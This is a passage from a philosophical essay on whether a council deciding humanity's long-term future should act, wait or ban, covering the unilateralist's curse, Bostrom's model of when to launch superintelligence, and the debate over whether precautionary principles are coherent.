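The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for both kinds of check. It proposes a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that its supporters include the AI pioneer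 Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

Scientists could correctly judge a superintelligence safe and controllable without knowing what anyone should use it for. The people in control might still tell it to fill the galaxies with unconscious machines. Of the two conditions, only the requirement for public support could stop them, and only if the public knew about the plan and had reason to object.

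The statement does not specify how much agreement would be enough to lift the ban. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% in favour of the statement and 5% in favour of the status quo. If 64% of the public one day wanted to lift the ban, supporters of AI might call that strong public buy-in, while opponents might point to the other 36%. The ban would also have to bind every state and company able to build superintelligence, since any one of them that felt sure of itself could break it.

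### Institutions and mavericks

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often manage the curse already, which makes the principle of conformity unnecessary. Suppose a researcher uses a computer program to find a molecule that might treat malaria, and the program flags possible side effects. She should normally pass the molecule on anyway, because later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

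Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective system for controlling pollution, so the inventor should have been much more careful. Scientists who make flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them tend to rely on reviews designed for ordinary research. On this account, a decision about the endowment would need the principle more than almost any other, because it could do extreme harm, it would use new technology, and no tested institution exists for making it.

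A stronger objection is that people who act alone have often done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Loyalty, fear of punishment and a natural tendency to conform already keep most people from acting alone. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and that critics of a risky plan should explain what harm it would do.

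Bostrom and colleagues take this seriously. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most others with access presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among that group would have kept the papers secret. A vote that included the public might have gone the other way. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

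They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, or that humanity may simply have been lucky. The separate successes might amount to one large bet on science that happened to succeed. Mavericks may also have helped to offset an excessive respect for authority, in which case removing only the bias towards acting alone could make things worse. The earlier version also warns that the principle could strengthen groups that are already too powerful. If mafia bosses deferred to one another, for example, their cartel would be harder to break up. Governments planning to seize the endowment together could benefit in the same way.

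The historical cases are a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but a weaker reason to let one group settle the endowment. If Galileo had been wrong, later astronomers could have shown it, and if Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors could have gone back to their old habits. Tubman and Schindler helped particular people escape obvious danger without preventing later generations from choosing differently. A rule limited to permanent decisions on a vast scale would have left all four free to act.

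Such a rule might still stop a maverick who was right about the endowment. If most of humanity were about to adopt a plan that would create enormous suffering, the principle would require a lone group with the power to block it to defer, because blocking alone is also unilateral. The case for an exception is strong if blocking keeps the choice open and the plan would close it. Delaying a launch by ten years, for example, is much easier to reverse than launching.

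### When the consensus is wrong

A majority's reliability depends on how reliable its members are. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote. With 101 such voters, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

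Moral questions may often be of the second kind. If Williams is right that nearly every society has been party to a moral catastrophe, then majorities have repeatedly approved of terrible things. People with the same upbringing and interests will also share many errors, so a near-unanimous vote may be little better than one person's opinion. Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people who had different reasons to disagree.

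A consensus also becomes easier to manipulate once something valuable depends on it. A council that needed the approval of philosophers could fund the sympathetic ones, choose the reviewers itself and frighten the critics. After a generation, it might have the agreement it wanted without having corrected any mistakes. The groups that review the plan would need independent funding, and critics would need protection from people who stood to gain from it.

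An independent check can still be very informative. Suppose another body is right nine times in ten about whether a theory is true, and its errors are independent of the council's. The council's credence should rise from 0.9 to about 0.988 if that body agrees with it, and fall to 0.5 if it disagrees. In the version of the example where a wrong theory makes the future worth −9, a council with a credence of 0.9 has no more reason to act than to let humanity die out. Agreement from the other body would raise the expected value of acting to about 0.88, and disagreement would lower it to −4.

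Philosophers have argued about ethics for more than two thousand years and remain divided, so the council could not wait indefinitely for agreement. In the original version of the example, a review that raised the council's chance of being right to 99% would justify up to about 95 years of delay. If the reviewers were still deadlocked after that, the council would have lost more through the risk of extinction than it could gain from the reviewers' eventual agreement.

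## The view that waiting or forbidding can be the ruinous mistake

A council that waits for better knowledge or outside agreement is also acting on a conviction. It must believe that study will improve its theory, that humanity will survive the delay and that somebody will eventually end the delay, and any of these beliefs could be false. Critics of precaution argue that people who demand strong evidence before a bold step seldom demand it before a delay or a ban, although a delay or a ban could do as much damage.

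### How a ban could lose the endowment

Suppose a world government is 90% sure that settling space would fill the galaxies with suffering, so it forbids settlement forever. If it is wrong, it loses almost as much as a council that filled the galaxies with unconscious machines. Ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, but that is only 10^17 lives, compared with 10^35 across all the galaxies people could settle. Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk lists permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

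The government may be right to refuse to allow space settlement for now. If settlement has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and a 90% chance of being worth −1, its expected value is −0.8, which is worse than leaving space empty. But that does not justify a permanent ban, because later study might show that the fear of a bad outcome was mistaken.

A ban can be reversed, unlike the launch of a fleet of probes to distant galaxies, but people may never reverse it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps balking. Whenever a delay is due to end, people may decide "not today" and set another date. Even if nobody is weak-willed, each new generation of decision makers may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but he worries more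 about cases where a single body controls the timing, as the council does.

### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to precaution and set out its best-known version in 2005. He thinks humanity depends on people's freedom to invent things and try them out. He therefore argues that anyone who wants to restrict an activity should have to justify the restriction, using the best available science rather than public fear, and should count what people would lose without the activity. He would allow restrictions only against harms that are serious and reasonably probable, and only in proportion to those harms. He would also deal with known threats to health before hypothetical ones.

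This reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement. It also corrects a bias that arises because the victims of a delay are hard to see. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year and a regulator takes three extra years to approve it, 30,000 people die. Hardly any of their families will blame the regulator, though it would be clear whom to blame if the drug itself killed 300 people.

The principle works best when people can learn from a failure and try again, which the council cannot do. It also gives little protection against improbable disasters. Someone could dismiss a 1% chance of losing the endowment as too unlikely to justify a restriction, however large the expected loss.

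The principle also does not clearly favour the council's plan. Permanently deciding how every reachable galaxy is used would end everyone else's freedom to experiment, which More wants to protect. His argument is a stronger case against a permanent ban than for permanent action.

### How precaution can forbid every option

Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that they lead to paralysis. Both regulating and not regulating carry risks, so a rule against risky choices forbids both.

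Suppose a rule forbids the council from choosing any course with more than a 1% chance of permanently losing most of the endowment's value. Acting now breaks the rule because it has a 10% chance of causing such a loss. Waiting more than ten years also breaks it, because the accumulated risk of extinction passes 1% in the eleventh year. So does a permanent ban on settlement, which is certain to lose nearly all of the value. The rule may even forbid its own adoption, if a society that followed it would have more than a 1% chance of stagnating forever.

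Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, calls this problem "decisional paralysis". He thinks any sound account of precaution must consider every option, including leaving things as they are, and must count what people give up to be safe. In practice, people often avoid paralysis by looking only at the dangers of the new thing, so a rule may seem clear only because its users have ignored the risks of the alternatives.

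The council could avoid paralysis if five years of study would make it 99.9% sure. The combined chance of extinction or error would then be about 0.6%, and the council could obey the rule by waiting. The objection is strongest when every option is dangerous, which is also when people most want guidance.

### The people who die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 5.9 billion people would die during a 95-year delay, including most people now alive. If acting sooner could have saved them, the delay would harm them, even on the view that it is no loss if future people never exist.

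Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this argument to superintelligence, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison opponents have made.

In his simplest model, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

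(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Both figures assume that the only choices are to launch now or never, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer.

To find the best delay, Bostrom lets m₀ be the yearly risk of death before a launch, which is 1/40, and m₁ the risk after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. An immediate launch has a probability p of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that probability at a steady rate r. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is:

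t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, they should launch at once. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year's research removes a tenth of it, or 2 percentage points. During that year, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying and missing an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best delay is only about eight months.

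The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
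| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays tend to be longest when research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research gives people little reason to wait and very fast research soon makes waiting unnecessary.

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, but it rises to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life by 3% a year. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If each extra year is worth somewhat less to someone who already has many, the best delay is 1.1 years. These changes shift the best delay by a couple of years at most, but the assumptions matter much more at higher risks. With a 50% risk that research can't reduce, discounting at 3% changes the advice from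 launching at once to never launching, unless the later life would be much better.

He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a working system exists, because researchers can then test it. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose or less time to wait, they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the delay further.

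A badly run pause could also make things worse. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful countries or to military projects. Faster computers might accumulate in the meantime, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. Enforcing the pause might require controls so strong that governments became totalitarian. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

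### Replies to Bostrom

The results depend mainly on leaving future people out. About 62 million people die each year, less than one part in 10^27 of the lives the endowment could support. If all those lives count equally, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of losing them by only that fraction. Bostrom's earlier argument about astronomical waste led to roughly this conclusion.

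One reader in the forum discussion objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom tells other critics there that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might be one part of a more complex view, like a party in a "moral parliament". That is a fair reason to work out what the view implies, but it leaves open how much weight the view should get.

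Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, raises a different objection, that life expectancy is a poor guide to what living people want. Many of them care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, and he expects most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain than most from an early launch, yet he finds the idea abhorrent. He would at least require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. Bostrom does say that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that he is trying to inform such a decision, but humanity has no agreed way to give its consent.

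The case for speed is also weaker for the endowment than for medicine. Curing ageing does not require anyone to decide how distant galaxies will be used, so the council could allow medical research and leave the galaxies alone. It could not separate the two if the only route to a cure were a superintelligence powerful enough to determine how everything is used.

### How long the council could afford to wait

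Delay also puts galaxies out of humanity's reach. According to Ord, the volume of the universe that humanity can still reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or roughly three galaxies. He nevertheless argues in *The Precipice* (2020) against a "grand strategy of haste", because he thinks the loss should be judged as a share of humanity's potential. A year's delay would make up for that year's lost galaxies if it improved the chance of success by just one part in five billion.

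If lost galaxies were the only cost of waiting, T years of study would be worthwhile in the original version of the council example as long as:

0.99 × (1 − 1/5,000,000,000)^T > 0.90

The limit on the council's wait is about 480 million years, by which time humanity could reach about 9% fewer galaxies. Ord's own figures are similar, with a loss of about 2% after 100 million years and 20% after a billion. Counting the starlight wasted in the meantime would shorten the limit, but if the endowment stays usable for a billion years, the council could still wait tens of millions of years.

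The risk of extinction shortens the limit far more. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites three published estimates of the danger by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance of civilisational collapse in 2003. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six in 2020. Spreading each risk evenly over the years that remained until 2100 gives very different limits from the one for galaxies:

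| Danger during the wait | Yearly risk | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Rees's estimate | about 0.71% | about 13 years |
| The Oxford conference's estimate | about 0.23% | about 42 years |
| Ord's estimate | about 0.23% | about 42 years |
| The council example | 0.1% | about 95 years |
| A much safer world | one in a million | about 95,000 years |
| Lost galaxies only | none | about 480 million years |

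The estimates are informed guesses, and they measure different things. Civilisation might recover from the collapse Rees had in mind, and Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people would survive. Attendees at the Oxford conference may also have been unusually worried about such risks. But even if all three figures are ten times too high, the council can safely wait for centuries at most, unless it first makes the world much safer.

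These estimates include some danger that waiting would not add. The chance of a nuclear war builds up year by year, but the danger of launching a new technology arises only when someone launches it. If half of Ord's yearly figure came from launches that the council could postpone, the council's limit would double to about 84 years.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two kinds of risk against each other. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer raise the chance of success by a larger proportion than the background risk would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the total danger.

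### Why lasting danger makes protection less valuable

Thorstad argues that, counterintuitively, an act of protection can do less good the more danger humanity is in, because someone who saves humanity from one danger saves it only until the next.

He starts with a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human life is worth v and has the same probability r of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

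v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose someone halves this century's risk from 20% to 10% but cannot change the risk in later centuries. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is worth five centuries. Raising the chance of survival by 10 percentage points is therefore worth half a century. Halving a risk of 2% raises that chance by only one percentage point, but the expected future is then worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is the same. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is never worth more than one century.

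Thorstad considers several ways protection could be more valuable. If a century's value grows in proportion to how far away it is, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a present century when the risk is 20% per century, but 50 present centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that distance, the figures are 4.5 and almost 50,000. He also imagines an action that cuts the risk in every future century by a tenth. At a risk of 20% per century, even this is worth only five ninths of the present century.

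The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points, and the future after it is worth about 10,000 centuries. The benefit is about 200 centuries, 2,000 times as much as in the simple model. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils" hypothesis for the claim that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, and he thinks the evidence for it is weak.

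This is a problem for both sides of the argument about delay. People who want the council to protect the endowment must assume that humanity can survive long enough to use it, while those who want it to hurry because extinction is likely must assume that acting would remove the danger. In the council example, the risk ends as soon as the council acts. If the same risk continued afterwards, acting sooner would not save the endowment.

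Settling space might make the hopeful assumption true. Ord points out that a civilisation spread over many worlds could survive disasters that destroyed some of them, but that wars and ideologies could spread between settlements while they stayed in contact. Settlement would protect least against a hostile AI that could travel as fast as the settlers.

### How much to spend on finding out more

A council that decided to study before acting would still need to know when it had studied enough. Munthe argues that the size of an existential risk can make this almost impossible to judge. A regulator can set a standard of evidence for a new drug and stop there, because at some point making a decision matters more than gaining further certainty. But when a mistake could destroy nearly everything of value, further certainty always seems more important than deciding. Inquiry could then absorb all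 of a society's time and money, which Munthe compares to matter falling into a black hole.

Munthe also compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which tells people to worship God because even a small chance of escaping eternal torment outweighs the burden of worship. If any possibility of humanity's end justifies unlimited effort, it is hard to see why the possibility of hell does not. Häggström replied in a 2016 book that the religious claims have much weaker support, and that he wants only moderate research into existential risks. Munthe answers that Häggström needs to justify setting a cut-off for weak evidence, and also stopping at moderate research when so much is at stake.

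One of his proposed limits relies on a "good enough" option. Suppose a society can use a new technology at once, never use it, or choose one of eight programmes of study, each longer than the last. If the fourth is good enough, choosing a shorter programme would be irresponsible, and choosing a longer one would be hard to justify.

It is hard to say what makes an option good enough. Choosing a compromise among the available options doesn't work, because if one danger outweighs almost everything else, the compromise will still be to spend nearly everything on it. Munthe prefers a fixed standard, under which people would not close hospitals or stop providing clean water to study a remote threat. He admits that nobody has worked out what that standard should be. The council could treat a credence of 0.97 as good enough, but his theory gives no reason to choose 0.97 over 0.95 or 0.99.

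His other limit is to agree on stopping points before the work begins. People are reluctant to start a vast project with no end, and once they have started one, they tend to find reasons to continue. Fixed stopping points make them more likely both to begin and to stop. The dates can be somewhat arbitrary, since they only have to work reasonably well. Munthe considers this approach slightly more promising.

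A rule to study until the council reached a credence of 0.99 or until 95 years had passed would certainly be easier to use. But the council would also have to decide in advance what to do if time ran out. Unlike an ordinary research project, which can simply close, it would have to act on a theory it still doubted, extend the deadline or give up the endowment. The fixed date could also become a bad one if the yearly risk of extinction turned out to be ten times higher or lower than the council had thought.

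The black hole threatens the council less than it would a rich and safe society. The council has a reason to stop studying, because each year of study risks the same loss that study is meant to prevent. A society that faced little danger while it waited would lack that reason. It might keep funding studies instead of schools and hospitals, and never settle any stars.

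## Whether a precautionary rule can be stated without contradiction

Sunstein objects that strong precaution can forbid every option. The philosopher Martin Peterson raises a more basic objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He argues that no version of the principle can serve as a rule for choosing between acts that might be fatal, because every version conflicts with other requirements that a reasonable rule should meet. If he is right, the council cannot rank its plans by a precautionary rule without giving up at least one of those requirements.

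### Peterson's two theorems

Peterson has in mind decision makers who can say that one disaster is likelier than another without putting a number on either. Let L(X) be the likelihood that an act X ends in catastrophe. X ≻ Y means that X is better than Y, X ~ Y that they are equally good, and X ≿ Y that X is at least as good as Y. The simplest version he considers is:

If L(X) > L(Y), then Y ≻ X. If L(X) = L(Y), then X ~ Y.

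It conflicts with a condition he calls covariance, which is that a bad outcome is better the less likely it is, other things being equal. If an act has two possible outcomes and the worse one occurs in the likelier state of the world, swapping them improves the act. Peterson's own proof used two further conditions, but Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that these two are enough. Suppose the council has a choice of two plans:

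| | Theory right (90%) | Theory wrong in one way (7%) | Theory wrong in another way (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Excellent future | Empty galaxies | Galaxies full of suffering |
| Plan Y | Excellent future | Galaxies full of suffering | Empty galaxies |

Plans X and Y both have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the precautionary rule ranks them as equal. They differ only in that the probabilities of the two possible catastrophes are swapped, making the worse one less likely under X. By covariance, X is therefore better, which contradicts the equal ranking.

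A defender can easily repair this by dropping the clause about ties. The council could minimise the chance of catastrophe and use expected value to choose between plans that tie. That rule is consistent but extreme. Under it, the council would choose a plan that settles a single star at a 0.999% risk of catastrophe over one that fills the endowment with good lives at a 1% risk.

Peterson's second theorem concerns a milder rule that ignores negligible risks and small differences between risks. Here d is the smallest difference that counts, and w(X, s) is the value of act X in state s.

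| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to end in an equally bad catastrophe, it is worse | If L(Z) − L(X) ≥ d, then X ≻ Z |
| Archimedes | A better chance of ordinary goods can exactly make up for some increase in the risk of catastrophe | For an act X, there is an act Y with L(Y) > L(X) and Y ~ X |
| Total order | Of any two acts, one is at least as good as the other, and the ranking is transitive | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X; if Z ≿ Y and Y ≿ X, then Z ≿ X |
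| Dominance | An act that does at least as well in every state is not worse | If w(X, s) ≥ w(Y, s) for every s, then not Y ≻ X |

Peterson proves that no rule can satisfy all four. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger result, which doesn't need dominance and requires only that the ordinary goods make up for the extra risk at least, rather than exactly. His proof works by small steps. Suppose that a difference of one percentage point is sufficient, and that the council has three plans:

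| State | Likelihood | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent |
| 2 | 30% | Good | Excellent | Excellent |
| 3 | 37.8% | Good | Good | Excellent |
| 4 | 0.6% | Good | Good | Catastrophe |
| 5 | 0.6% | Good | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 6 | 1% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Moving from X to Y raises the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 1.6% and doubles the chance of an excellent future. The council may think this is worth it, and the precaution condition allows that judgement because the difference in risk is less than a point. The same goes for moving from Y to Z, which raises the risk to 2.2%. If Z is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as X, then Z is at least as good as X. But Z is 1.2 points riskier than X, so the precaution condition implies that X is better than Z. Smaller steps would lead to the same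 contradiction through a longer chain, as long as no step is negligible.

### What a defender could give up

Stefánsson's proof does not use dominance, so giving up dominance would not remove the contradiction. Giving up transitivity would remove it but leave the council open to exploitation. Starting with X, the council would be willing to swap X for Y and then Y for Z. It would then give up, say, one galaxy to get X back, and would have its original plan and one galaxy fewer.

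Rejecting all trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary goods is consistent, but few defenders of precaution want to do so. Stefánsson points out that most people support AI research for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses, even though scholars have warned that it might lead to catastrophe. Someone who rejects all such trade-offs must hold that no benefit, however large, could justify a non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe.

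A defender could instead replace the difference between risks with a fixed limit, so that an act below the limit is better than an act above it. This keeps the ranking transitive, but it can produce a conflict when the council makes several decisions. Suppose the limit is 1% and the council is considering two unrelated technologies. Approving either one raises its risk of causing a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the benefits make approval the better choice in each case. The total risk is about 1.2% if the council approves both, which is over the limit, and about 0.4% if it rejects both. Under the rule, the council should therefore approve each technology when considering it separately, even though rejecting both is better than approving both.

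Stefánsson thinks any good rule for public policy should avoid this, because otherwise a regulator would have to consider together every product she might ever approve. That is a serious practical problem, but less damaging than intransitivity. The risks do add up, as in Vredenburgh's example of a hundred AI releases, and anyone persuaded by the argument about repeated ruin will want to judge them together anyway.

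### Boyer-Kassem's reply

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but rejects its premises. He argues that Peterson assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when the list is incomplete. For example, a list of the possible effects of the refrigerant gases called CFCs would have omitted damage to the ozone layer before anyone suspected it.

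He also thinks that Archimedes begs the question. The point of singling out catastrophes is that ordinary benefits can't make up for them, and Archimedes implies that sometimes they can, so he finds it unsurprising that the two claims lead to a contradiction.

His other objection is that Peterson's precaution condition takes into account only the likeliest catastrophe for each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. For illustration, suppose one method kills the repair team in one situation, which has a 3% chance, and the other kills it in six situations, each with a 1% chance. Under Peterson's condition, we compare 3% with 1% and choose the second method, although its total risk is 6%. Stefánsson answers that the six situations should count as one because they lead to the same result. He concedes that cases with several different catastrophes are harder, and restricts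 the condition to acts with one possible catastrophe each. This restriction doesn't make the principle consistent, because a general rule that gives contradictory results in simple cases is still contradictory.

Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer every objection. Boyer-Kassem maintained the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), and particularly doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to outcomes whose values cannot be compared.

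### Stewart's extension

Stewart extends it by asking which options are acceptable instead of which are better. From a set of plans, a choice function picks out those the council may choose. It can pick several without ranking them, so the council might accept both a plan that favours liberty and one that favours happiness without having a view on which is better. Stewart also allows that one event may be neither more likely than another, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

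His version of Archimedes asks for very little. It says that there is at least one pair of plans, with the same possible outcomes, where one plan is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe and is still acceptable. For instance:

| | Settles one star system | Fills the endowment with good lives | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Plan Y | 2% | 95.5% | 2.5% |

If a difference of one point is sufficient, the council may not choose Y under the precaution condition. Anyone who thinks the council may choose Y, even without thinking Y better, has to reject the condition. This is hardly a proof, since the two assumptions openly contradict each other, as Boyer-Kassem had said of Peterson's original assumptions. But it shows that a critic needs only one acceptable exception to refute a rule that is supposed to have none.

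It also shows that treating values as incomparable does not solve the problem, contrary to what Boyer-Kassem hoped. If X and Y are incomparable, neither rules out the other, so the council may choose either, which the precaution condition does not allow. To keep the condition, a defender has to compare the values after all, by saying that avoiding catastrophe always takes priority over ordinary goods.

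His objection about incomplete lists is harder to answer. Stewart allows the outcomes to be vague and provisional, but doubts that a precautionary rule has any interesting use if nobody can specify any outcomes. Stefánsson sets aside complete ignorance, where nobody can compare any likelihoods. The theorems therefore do not apply to a council that has no idea what might go wrong, but a rule that compares the chances of catastrophe could not guide that council either.

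### Weighing first and caution second

Stewart thinks the conflict may arise because people try to weigh risks against benefits and rule out the riskier option in a single step. He suggests doing these separately, in that order. The council first keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one set of probabilities it considers reasonable. From these, it chooses the option whose lowest expected value across all those sets of probabilities is highest.

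Suppose one group of advisers trusts the council's theory and fears that a worse government would take over during a delay, while another group distrusts the theory and expects study to improve it.

| | Expected value, first group | Expected value, second group | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wait and study | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Leave the endowment alone forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

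A council that was simply cautious would leave the endowment alone, because that option's lowest value, 0, is higher than the lowest value of any other option. A council following Stewart's rule would eliminate that option, because neither group thinks it is best, and then choose waiting over acting.

This compromise is attractive, but it has the odd result that the council's choice can depend on an option it would not take. If acting now became impossible, the council would switch from waiting to leaving the endowment alone, because the first group would then rank leaving it alone above waiting, and that option would survive the first step and win the second. The rule also gives no extra protection when the probabilities are settled. The original council example has only one set of probabilities, so the rule simply maximises expected value.

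Stewart notes that the philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that avoiding catastrophe comes first and expected value second. This is closer to what most people mean by precaution, but it allows no trade-offs between the two.

### Steel's requirement of proportion

Daniel Steel defends precaution at length in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Boyer-Kassem (2016), in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, describes the book as a defence of a reasonable use of the principle, which Steel considers indispensable. Steel thinks that people can adjust the principle's damage and knowledge conditions to the case, provided that the remedy is proportionate. Proportionality requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. It also requires efficiency, meaning that people should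 choose the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis. In the earlier case of a 50-year wait, the combined chance of extinction or error is about 5.8%, compared with 10% if the council acts now. A limit of 1% would forbid both, so it fails the test of consistency. A limit of 6% forbids acting and permits waiting. Any limit between 5.8% and 10% has the same result, so the council doesn't have to justify an exact figure, though it does have to explain why it should not choose 12%, which would permit both.

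Proportion does not help Steel much against Peterson. Steel accepts that his principle implies the precaution condition, so he has to reject another condition, and he chooses Archimedes. He argues that people often have only rough categories, such as "good" and "excellent" outcomes or "some" and "strong" evidence, and so can't say exactly how much extra evidence of catastrophe would offset a better chance of excellence. This is true, but Stefánsson's proof needs only some trade that is clearly worthwhile. A person can be sure that a house is worth more than a bicycle without knowing the price of either. Steel has since told Stefánsson that he reads the results as identifying the principles that a defender of precaution must reject. That position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the modest trade-offs Steel wanted to allow.

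### Rival catastrophes and minimum evidence

Manson objected to rules that set the knowledge condition at mere possibility. Such a rule works like Pascal's wager, because the size of the disaster settles the decision however improbable the disaster is. The usual reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish people for worshipping the first one. Similarly, for any precaution, someone can imagine a catastrophe that would follow from it.

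For example, if the mere possibility of destroying humanity is enough to forbid an action, the rule forbids the council both to settle other stars and to stay at home. Settling other stars might attract a hostile civilisation that would destroy humanity, but staying at home might let the same civilisation find all of humanity on one undefended planet. A council that noticed only the first danger would get a clear answer, but the answer would depend on which danger it happened to think of.

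The natural repair is to require a minimum of evidence. Steel's version requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could lead to catastrophe. The possibility of a hostile civilisation then no longer counts for or against the activity unless someone has real grounds for expecting one. The requirement also makes the rule usable in ordinary cases, where there is often evidence that a new chemical is dangerous but none that banning it would end the world.

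The repair has two drawbacks. First, it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of, such as the one from CFCs, which came into use decades before chemists proposed a mechanism by which they could destroy ozone. Second, it does not settle the endowment case, because the council has good reason to think both that its theory might be wrong and that humanity might die out while it waits. Since both dangers pass the test, the council has to compare how likely and how bad they are. It is then ranking acts by their risks, so Peterson's theorems apply again.

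### Allowing for unpleasant surprises

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a way to account for dangers that nobody has listed. They assign each state of the world a number between 0 and 1, called its degree of membership, instead of classifying it as possible or impossible. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. A residual state r stands for everything missing from the list.

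Suppose that an option e looks better than an option f in the listed states, but is more open to unpleasant surprises. The safer option f is at least as good overall if:

μ(r)δₗ ≥ Σ μ(s)[w(e, s) − w(f, s)]

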